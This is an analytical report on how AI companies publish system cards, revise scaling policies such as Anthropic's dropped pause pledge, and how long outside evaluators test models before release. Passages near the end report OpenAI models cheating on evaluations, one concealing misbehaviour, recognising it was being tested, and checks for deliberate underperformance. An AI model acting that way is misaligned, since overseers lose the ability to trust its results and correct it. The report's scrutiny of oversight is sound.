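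Such poor record-keeping is common. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that companies rarely update a model's documentation after major changes to the model, and that versioning is "ad hoc or entirely absent". *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes that companies record each update and each fixed hazard in their system cards, much as programmers keep software change logs. Until companies do this, outsiders have to keep the record themselves. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, does some of this on a public tracker called Watchtower.

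### Late and missing system cards

The simplest measure is the number of days between the first public use of a model and the publication of its safety report.

| Model | First public use | Safety report | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 (short card) | 22 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No report |
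| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | None |
| Anthropic Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | None |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 (selected organisations) | 3 September 2026 | None |

Gemini 2.5 Pro caused the longest argument. Google launched it as an "experimental" model and advertised it as its most capable yet. Two weeks later Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that Google had published no card, apparently violating the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the G7's October 2023 code of conduct. Google had told them on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

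The card that followed was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" and said a detailed technical report would come once the final version was fully available.

Google can reasonably argue that it kept to the strict wording of the White House commitments, because they set no deadline for the report. But the report is supposed to cover the tests a company ran to decide whether the model was fit to deploy, and customers need that information when they start using the model, not 22 days later. Outsiders also can't tell from a late model card whether Google finished its tests in March and was slow to write them up, as its statement implies, or was still finishing some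 of them after launch.

Google took even longer to address outside testing of the model. At Seoul it had promised to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in its risk assessments. In April it did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. At the end of August, five months after launch, British lawmakers had accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust, and the company responded that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers check its models and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception", according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

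#### Does a "preview" count as a release?

Google's defence depends on how it labelled the model, which it called "experimental" in March, "preview" in April and generally available in June. It tied the full technical report to general availability. Fortune wrote that the longer report came out in late June, months after the release of the full version, so the magazine was counting from an earlier release than Google was.

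Google's way of counting has some merit. An experimental model may change every few weeks, so a long report on it would soon be out of date. Early users also help find faults, as in any staged release.

This argument is weak because Google let ordinary subscribers use the experimental model from the start. It would be a good argument if Google had limited access to approved testers, since the chance that someone misuses a model depends on who can use it, not on what it is called. Google also published a card on 16 April, in the fourth week, when the model was still a preview, so it could have published one on the first day.

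Google DeepMind lists no model card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and explains in a footnote that it released the model "as an experimental model only". By this reasoning, a company could open a model to the public, call it experimental until the next one replaces it, and never have to publish a report. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that civil society groups had the same worry about how Google DeepMind releases models. A promise about "public releases" is useful only if it applies from the first day that an ordinary customer can use the model.

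OpenAI had a better excuse for GPT-4.1. It said the model would get no separate card because it was not a frontier model. The July 2023 commitments did not cover models less capable than the leading ones, and GPT-4.1 was not even OpenAI's strongest. Google could not use that excuse for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it was advertising as the leader on common benchmarks. OpenAI published the card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on the day it extended access from its $200-a-month subscribers to cheaper plans. By then, the first group had used the tool for 23 days without a card.

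#### Whether practice has improved

Safety reporting has improved for the most prominent models. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all published cards on launch day for the 2026 releases in the table, and the cards for Fable 5 and Astra contain far more than six pages of test results. This may be partly due to California's SB 53, which since January 2026 has required developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a model.

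Updates between major launches are harder to judge. On 12 February 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on a problem. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. Google replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card.

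Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all week. The timing fits, but extra reasoning time can also raise puzzle scores, and Google has not confirmed her inference. If she is right, the real lag was seven days, and readers could not have learned this from Google's list of cards, which has no entries for unannounced models.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can still publish an overdue safety report, but once it deletes a promise, there is nothing left to wait for. The most important deletion so far came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with Version 3.0.

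The old policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), matched its capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for instance, covered models that could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. It required filters against misuse and protection against theft by criminals. If Anthropic could not meet the standard at once, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, it had to withdraw the model from customers or delete the weights. If a model in training proved as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training" until that security was in place.

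The first page of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harshest steps. A footnote near the end allowed the company to lower the required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards.

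Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are now in the second group, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Temporary measures, then withdrawal of the model or deletion of its weights; pause in training | Delay required only in two situations that depend on competitors |
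| Protection already in place (ASL-3) | Required | Anthropic will maintain or improve it |
| Protection against theft by governments | Required at the highest AI-research threshold | Recommended to the industry |
| Written case that an AI able to do a junior researcher's job is safe | Required | Threshold removed; regular risk reports instead |
| Outside checks | Yearly review of procedure | The same, plus review of some risk reports |

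Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match them before continuing.

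This leaves out the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak or unknown safeguards. Anthropic also judges the evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often know too little to tell whether either situation applies. An outsider would find it very hard to show that Anthropic should have delayed and didn't. Version 3.1, five weeks later, clarified that the company can still pause whenever it sees fit, which was always true and doesn't commit it to doing so.

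#### What Anthropic put in its place

Anthropic added three things, and parts of them are easier to check than the old pledge was.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments" but promises to grade itself on them publicly and to keep old roadmaps online, so anyone can see whether it lowered a goal it was about to miss. On 2 April 2026, after 37 days, Anthropic reported that it had met two of the goals. One was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects, and the other was to finish an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve safeguards. Launching projects is an easy goal to meet, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

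Risk Reports come out every three to six months and cover all of Anthropic's public models, along with internal ones that pose significant extra risk. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the overall risk, explain why it thinks the benefits justify it, and list cases where its practice departed from the previous report. Anthropic does not have to publish a report with each release, but when a new public model is significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must publish a discussion of what has changed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must also approve it.

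The outside review requirement is the weakest of the additions. Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic's own leaders judge that the public version cuts too much for a reader to assess its conclusions. The reviewer then sees an almost complete text and has 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic does not have to wait for the comments before releasing a model. In April, version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewer, making the policy stricter on this point than it was in February.

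#### The case for the change

Anthropic's official reason is that one company cannot keep the world safe by stopping. If it paused while others continued, it says, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

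Holden Karnofsky gave a longer and franker account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He helped invent this kind of policy in 2023, later joined Anthropic, and led the rewrite. He thinks the old policy worked well when a goal was hard but reachable. It got many departments to cooperate on filters against biological misuse, which he doubts they would have done otherwise.

The next level, however, would have required protection against hackers working for governments, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years. He also thinks that a pause by one company would persuade nobody. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the biological risk was low. Nine months later, after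 a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that stopped work in this "grey zone" would seem to be raising a false alarm.

The old rule therefore gave Anthropic a strong reason not to notice that a model had crossed a line. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its systems lacked the relevant abilities, though he says he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls as a result. He isn't a neutral witness, but this admission doesn't flatter his employer. It is relevant to every safety framework with thresholds that are burdensome to cross, because the company that would carry the burden also decides whether it has crossed them.

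Karnofsky also wrote that Anthropic dropped the rule early because it was already distorting the company's work every day, and because dropping it just before it applied would have sent competitors a worse signal.

#### The case against it

The critics' main complaint is that people had relied on the pledge. In his commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collected earlier statements by Anthropic staff about it. When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the 2023 text, which committed Anthropic to pause whenever its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the forum's discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him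 more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance.

Hubinger answered that he had said only that the lines were clear, never that Anthropic couldn't move them. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding, but was surprised at how few critics could say exactly who had promised them what. Habryka's reply to this kind of defence was that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change its commitment at any time, and that objection is hard to answer.

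Both sides can cite the old document, which makes a commitment on its first page and allows an exception in footnote 17. But that exception is narrower than the one Anthropic later claimed for itself. It applied only when *another* company was about to pass a threshold without proper safeguards. Version 3.0, as Mowshowitz notes, lets Anthropic be the first to do so.

Williams and Freund compared the two texts for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They began with a negative view of the change and ended with a more positive one. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise the company would not have kept. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because publishing a gloomy Risk Report will not cause the scandal that breaking a public pledge would have.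 According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter, the director of METR, liked the new reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which risk rises a little with each model and no threshold triggers an alarm.

By its own account, Anthropic withdrew the pledge before any model had required it to pause, so it did not break the pledge in the narrow sense. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic broke its word to the people who relied on it, still prefers an open withdrawal to a silent change right before a release. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Outsiders should now read a company's promise to pause as a description of its current plans.

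### Clauses that depend on competitors

Several companies have provisions like Anthropic's footnote. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 safety frameworks that existed in October 2025 let the company consider competitors' models when deciding how much protection its own model needs.

| Company | When the clause appeared | What it lets the company do |
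|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023, for extreme emergencies; much broader from October 2024 | Lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Adjust its safeguards if another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025; reworded September 2025 | Adjust security if public models with weaker security are about as capable |
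| Meta | February 2025 | Count only harm that its model would "uniquely enable" |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Measure danger against other available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Measure danger against public research and existing tools |

(Version 3.0 has since replaced Anthropic's clause.)

The reasoning sounds sensible, since strict safeguards on a model annoy its customers without protecting anyone if people can already get the same dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model.

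To use such a clause honestly, a company has to establish that the other model is as dangerous as its own, that the other model's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not add to the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish any of these reliably. In May 2025 Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it knows much less about other companies' models. Competitors keep many of their safeguards secret, so those safeguards may look weaker than they are. Some harms also grow with the number of users. If one chatbot gives bad advice to suicidal people, a second that does the same will reach people the first did not.

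The clauses can also trigger one another. Meta considers a model's benefits when it decides how to release anything below its most serious threshold. If those benefits lead it to release a model with light safeguards, the other companies can cite that model as grounds for relaxing their own, and each may truthfully say that it added only a little risk. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could not persuade a regulator to accept lower standards by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

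The important difference for checking a release is whether the company has to tell anyone. If OpenAI adjusts its safeguards, it promises to acknowledge this publicly, to stay more protective than the other developer and to share information that supports its claim. It would break that promise if it lowered its safeguards without an announcement. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, while they are deciding how dangerous the model is. A model that adds little to what is already available may never reach the threshold, so the company has no safeguard to lower and nothing to announce.

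Anthropic's earlier policy started from strict safeguards and let the company relax them if others were lax. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic starts from a lower level and promises to go higher if others do, or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is similar. This could raise standards, but only if another company moves first.

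### Learning or evasion?

The best signs of a company's motives for rewriting a rule are whether it gave notice, whether it gave reasons that fit the change, and what it released next. Four of Anthropic's revisions are useful examples, partly because Anthropic keeps its old versions online, which makes it easier to criticise than most companies.

| Revision | What Anthropic loosened | Notice | Next launch |
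|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months, not three | Announced, with an admission that it had missed the old deadline | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7 days |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance | In the change log, not in the web summary | Claude Opus 4, 52 days |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Protection against theft by insiders | Announced as "minor", with a redline | Claude Opus 4, 8 days |
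| 3.0, February 2026 | The pause | Announced and explained at length; no redline | Mythos Preview, 42 days |

Anthropic's change of October 2024 seems to reflect learning, though it may look suspicious that the company missed a deadline and then doubled it. Anthropic had missed the deadline by three days and disclosed this publicly, when nobody outside would have found out. It also gave the plausible reason that testing every three months left its staff too little time to improve the tests. The change came a week before a launch, but closeness to a release proves little by itself, because a company that releases a model every month or two will make almost any revision close to a release.

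In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3. Garrison Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, found that it had launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards before fully defining ASL-4. Anthropic told him that the 2023 text was "outdated" and that past versions of the policy and descriptions of major changes were on its website. They were, and the change log for March 2025 records the decision not to keep the promise. But the website's summary for the same date mentions only the looser commitment that replaced it. Anthropic didn't conceal the dropped promise, but by making it harder to find than its replacement, the company came closer to concealment than it should want to.

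Version 2.2 is the most troubling of the four because it changed a security standard just before the first model had to meet it. Anthropic called it a minor revision of a footnote. It removed "sophisticated insiders" from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security must stop. The footnote defines these insiders as people who have lasting access to the systems that handle the model's weights or can request temporary access. Eight days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Its reason for the change was coherent. It said the main biological danger was that many people would get access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of a few employees. Karnofsky later wrote that some people at the company had understood ASL-3 to cover technical staff with authorised access, and that protecting against them would have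 been unrealistic in the time available. If they had read the old rule correctly, Opus 4 would probably have failed it.

The most useful question about any revision is whether releasing the next model would have broken the old policy. For Version 3.0 the answer is mixed. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior researcher, which under the old policy would have required a written case for their safety. Two weeks later it removed that threshold. But it had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which covers many of the same issues, so it doesn't seem to have been trying to avoid the work. It did escape the more demanding duty at the next level, and Karnofsky said openly that this was the purpose of the change.

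Anthropic was less careful about procedure. In Version 2.2, it had promised to publish changes before they took effect and to record the differences in a change log. It published Version 3.0 on the day it took effect, and that version relaxed the rule to allow publication "prior to or on" that day. In the change log, Anthropic calls the new version a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation elsewhere. A line-by-line comparison would have marked nearly all the text as changed, but a list of the dropped commitments would have fitted on a page. Williams and Freund had to work out that list themselves.

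One deletion they found has no explanation. In version 2.2, Anthropic listed hacking as an ability to watch and said it would consider "phased deployments for models with advanced cyber capabilities". Version 3.0 leaves this out. Six weeks later, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, although anyone going by the edit would have expected a normal launch.

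## What testers, employees and court records say about testing time

Release dates and old versions of a policy seldom show how long anyone tested a model before its release. Outsiders learn this mostly from people who took part: employees, outside evaluators and, since 2026, witnesses in court. The White House commitments set no minimum time for tests, so a short *testing window* (the time evaluators have with a model before its release) doesn't break them, but it does affect how much assurance a promise to test provides.

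### The Financial Times report

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the matter (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). The eight, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had recently been given "just days" for work that would normally take several months (TechBriefly, *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns*, 2025). GPT-4 had been tested for six months before its release in 2023, and testers had found some of its worrying abilities only after two months. OpenAI was now hurrying to release o3, and did so five days after the article appeared.

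The sources thought OpenAI was rushing to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called the pace "reckless", and City AM repeated the quotation in *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

They also complained about what OpenAI was testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two of these complaints. One was about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen material. OpenAI had said it would use fine-tuning to test whether someone could adapt a model for purposes such as making biological weapons. These tests are expensive because they need custom data and outside experts, and the Financial Times found that OpenAI had run them only on older, weaker models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuning result for the older GPT-4o and none for newer models.

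The second complaint was that OpenAI often tested *checkpoints*, versions of a model saved during development, and then released a later version. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard requires fine-tuning and that the company follows best practices and documents them openly.

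In the system card it published with o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI wrote that it had tested the models throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, then run a final set of automated tests on the versions it planned to launch. METR's tests covered earlier checkpoints. So the two sides agree that much of the testing was on earlier versions, but disagree about whether this matters. Outsiders could settle that only if OpenAI published results from the same tests on both the earlier and the launch versions.

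In the card's appendix, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also reported that "operational constraints" had reduced some of its tests to a single attempt. Apollo obtained no results for certain o3 tests. OpenAI did not highlight these limits, and Apollo did not say whether the constraints were time, money or technical trouble.

The fall from six months to a few days is harder to confirm, because the two figures may measure different things. "Six months" may be the whole period between a working model and its release, while "days" is the time particular testers had with it. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, but it did not say how long each could use the model. METR had about two weeks with o3, or three by its own count, which is far less than six months but more than the headline suggests.

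Eight sources are a lot for a story like this, and they had good reason to stay anonymous, since they could have lost their jobs or future testing work by speaking openly. But readers can't tell how many of the eight worked on o3 or how much of the testing each saw. Even employees may not see enough to judge. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and said, "I could never really tell what we had promised". When Obsolete asked OpenAI about the Financial Times story, a spokesperson referred it to the updated Preparedness Framework, which sets no minimum testing time.

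### Testing windows in 2025 and 2026

Evaluators' reports and the companies' system cards are more precise than anonymous accounts, though many give no dates. The blogger miclchen collected the publicly known testing periods in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so the figures in the table that come only from this list deserve a little caution.

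The table includes two evaluators besides METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's testing body, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Stated window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | miclchen, quoting OpenAI; METR also gives a week |
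| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in a single week | miclchen, quoting METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | OpenAI; miclchen, quoting METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo | Less than a week | miclchen, quoting a paper |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR |
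| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | miclchen, quoting Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2 to 3 days of red-teaming | miclchen, quoting Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | miclchen, citing Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints | miclchen, quoting OpenAI |

These windows have not shrunk steadily. METR had only six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and a week with GPT-4.5, but three weeks with GPT-5. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that METR's head, Beth Barnes, said OpenAI had given outside evaluators much more access than usual for GPT-5. The shortest window in the table is for an Anthropic model, so the problem that the Financial Times described was not limited to OpenAI. These cases cannot establish a general trend, because companies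 and evaluators choose whether to disclose a window.

Still, most of the testing periods are shorter than the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests of the gravest risks. GPT-5 came closest to this standard. METR received the first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July and OpenAI released the model on 7 August, 20 business days later, though METR's evaluation took only three of those four weeks.

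Time pressure has limited what evaluators could conclude. METR found that o1-preview did no better than the best public model it had tested, but could not confidently set an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities. Apollo received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. A reader who saw only Apollo's name in a list of outside testers could wrongly conclude that it had given one.

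METR's review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 came out in March, after the launch. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It said its confidence rested partly on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident, which was evidence Anthropic did not have when it decided to release the model. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the release was correct, but argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to reach the right answer reliably for Opus 5.

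A short test can still be valuable if it finds a problem. AISI needed only a few hours to find a partial jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, and a longer test would not have invalidated that finding. Reassuring results depend much more on time, because a tester who finds nothing in three days might have found a problem in five.

Testing can start too late even when testers are given plenty of time. METR told OpenAI that by the time it got access to GPT-5, the best time to act on any serious risks it found would already have passed. Some of the dangers METR studies arise before release, including what a model might do inside the company and what could happen if someone stole it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators often lack access and information as well as time, which can make their tests less rigorous.

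### Three ways to count a week

"One week of testing" can mean the full length of an evaluation, the days outsiders could use any version of the model, or the days they could use the version that customers received. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, includes a dated log, so readers can tell the three apart.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
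| 4 November | METR got access to an early checkpoint |
| 7 November | METR got access to a second checkpoint |
| 10 November | OpenAI answered the most critical of METR's questions about the model |
| 11 November | OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was the final one |
| 12 November | OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results and that METR should ideally run the tests again |
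| 14 November | METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report |
| 19 November | METR published its report |

METR describes this as a two-week evaluation, which is right for the whole project. It had outside access for ten days before it sent its preliminary report, and had the final version for seven of them. But METR used almost none of the results it collected before the bug warning, except where it was clearly discussing the early checkpoint. The warning came two days before the preliminary report. METR may have kept testing until it published, which would bring its useful time with the final version to about a week.

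So OpenAI could truthfully have said "two weeks" and an irritated tester "two days". None of these figures includes OpenAI's own tests, which may have started much earlier. A company that wants its testing time to sound long will count from the first checkpoint, and a critic will count from the last, so an outsider needs to use the same measure for both models to compare them fairly.

The short window probably did little damage in this case. METR was checking whether the model was a modest step up from GPT-5. It measured the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model can complete it half the time. The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, against 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Even when METR counted cheating as success and removed seven faulty tasks, the figure rose only to about 5 hours 15 minutes, far below what METR considered dangerous.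 METR's conclusion also relied on statements from OpenAI that it had not verified, such as that OpenAI had not trained the model in a way that would lead it to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning.

In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quotes an OpenAI whistleblower who told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." The whistleblower also said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

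According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, outside red-teamers had used various snapshots of the model from early March 2024, some ten weeks before the launch on 13 May. This doesn't refute the whistleblower, because the red-teamers were trying out unfinished versions, while the complaint was about the internal tests OpenAI needed to decide whether to launch. If the launch party was already booked, longer red-teaming in March would not have made that decision any more open.

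### What evaluators may publish

Much of what outsiders know about testing windows comes from METR, which works under conditions that could affect what it publishes. It tested both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve both reports. In the second report, METR (2026) said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that this review was for confidential material, not for conclusions about safety. The review did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

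METR accepts no payment for these evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to models. A harsh report might make a company less likely to invite METR back. AISI also had to rely on voluntary agreements with the companies.

METR's reports can be critical. It wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup, and that the model had concealed misbehaviour. It called the discovery of these faults "a reassuring sign" about OpenAI's ability to catch worse ones. METR gave its reasons for this view, though a suspicious reader could see it as lenient towards a company METR depends on. METR also warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to hide them, which no ordinary pre-release test could rule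 out.

Omissions are probably a bigger concern than false statements. An evaluator under a confidentiality agreement can be honest and still leave out what outsiders most want to know. For instance, METR said that it had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but didn't say for how long.

### Can automation replace time?

The companies' best argument is that testers now get more done in a day. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and repeat them when a new checkpoint arrives. For example, OpenAI's last automated tests on o3 answer part of the complaint about checkpoints, because they gave the version that customers received at least some testing.

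A large team can also do a lot of testing in a short time. Before releasing o3, OpenAI had red-teamers spend about 1,000 hours looking for ways to get dangerous biological advice, which 25 people working full time could do in a week. They flagged 309 unsafe conversations. OpenAI replayed these through a new monitoring system, which caught all but four. But OpenAI acknowledged that this test did not cover attackers who try something new after being blocked, and it relied on human monitoring for that.

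Automation helps much less with deciding what a result means. METR used an AI monitor to look for cheating in 385 test runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The monitor flagged 27 runs, but METR's staff judged that only 14 were real cheating. A monitor also checked 789 runs of GPT-5 and found no clear evidence that the model was deliberately underperforming. People who read some of those runs noticed that the model sometimes recognised it was being tested, and once correctly named the test.

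From the same test runs, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It relied partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. To resolve the problem, METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on, which take people time to write. Faster computers would not have helped, and more days with the same tasks might not have either.

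Heidecke's argument is therefore reasonable for a model that differs little from its predecessor, because most of the work is repeating old tests. It is weaker for a model with new abilities, which may need tests that nobody has written yet. Apollo had this difficulty with Opus 4.6. The worrying abilities that took two months to appear in GPT-4 are another reason for caution, though today's testers start with a much better idea of what to look for.

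### Sworn evidence from Musk v. OpenAI

Witnesses in court testify under oath and face cross-examination, unlike anonymous sources. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and others went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, accused them of betraying its non-profit mission. Several release decisions came up at the trial, although the case was not about whether any particular model was safe. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers against turning it into a debate on AI safety, according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*.

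The most serious allegation concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported from the courtroom that Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour as an expert on non-profits. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was testifying about what the alleged facts would mean if Molo proved them, and had not witnessed the release himself.

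Molo used the same method for an older complaint, that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without first going through OpenAI's safety review. Press reports had said the test took place in India without approval from a safety board the two companies shared. Business Insider reported that earlier witnesses had described the actions on Molo's list. Schizer said it would be "a big problem" for a chief executive to withhold that sort of information from the board.

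Other witnesses gave firsthand accounts. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company had become more focused on products and that it dissolved her team at the end of 2024. Natasha McCauley, a board member who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, said in a recorded deposition that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what he told it. These statements bear on whether OpenAI's internal checks worked, but they don't show how long OpenAI tested a model.

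| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and misled others about it | Contention by Musk's lawyer | Alleged |
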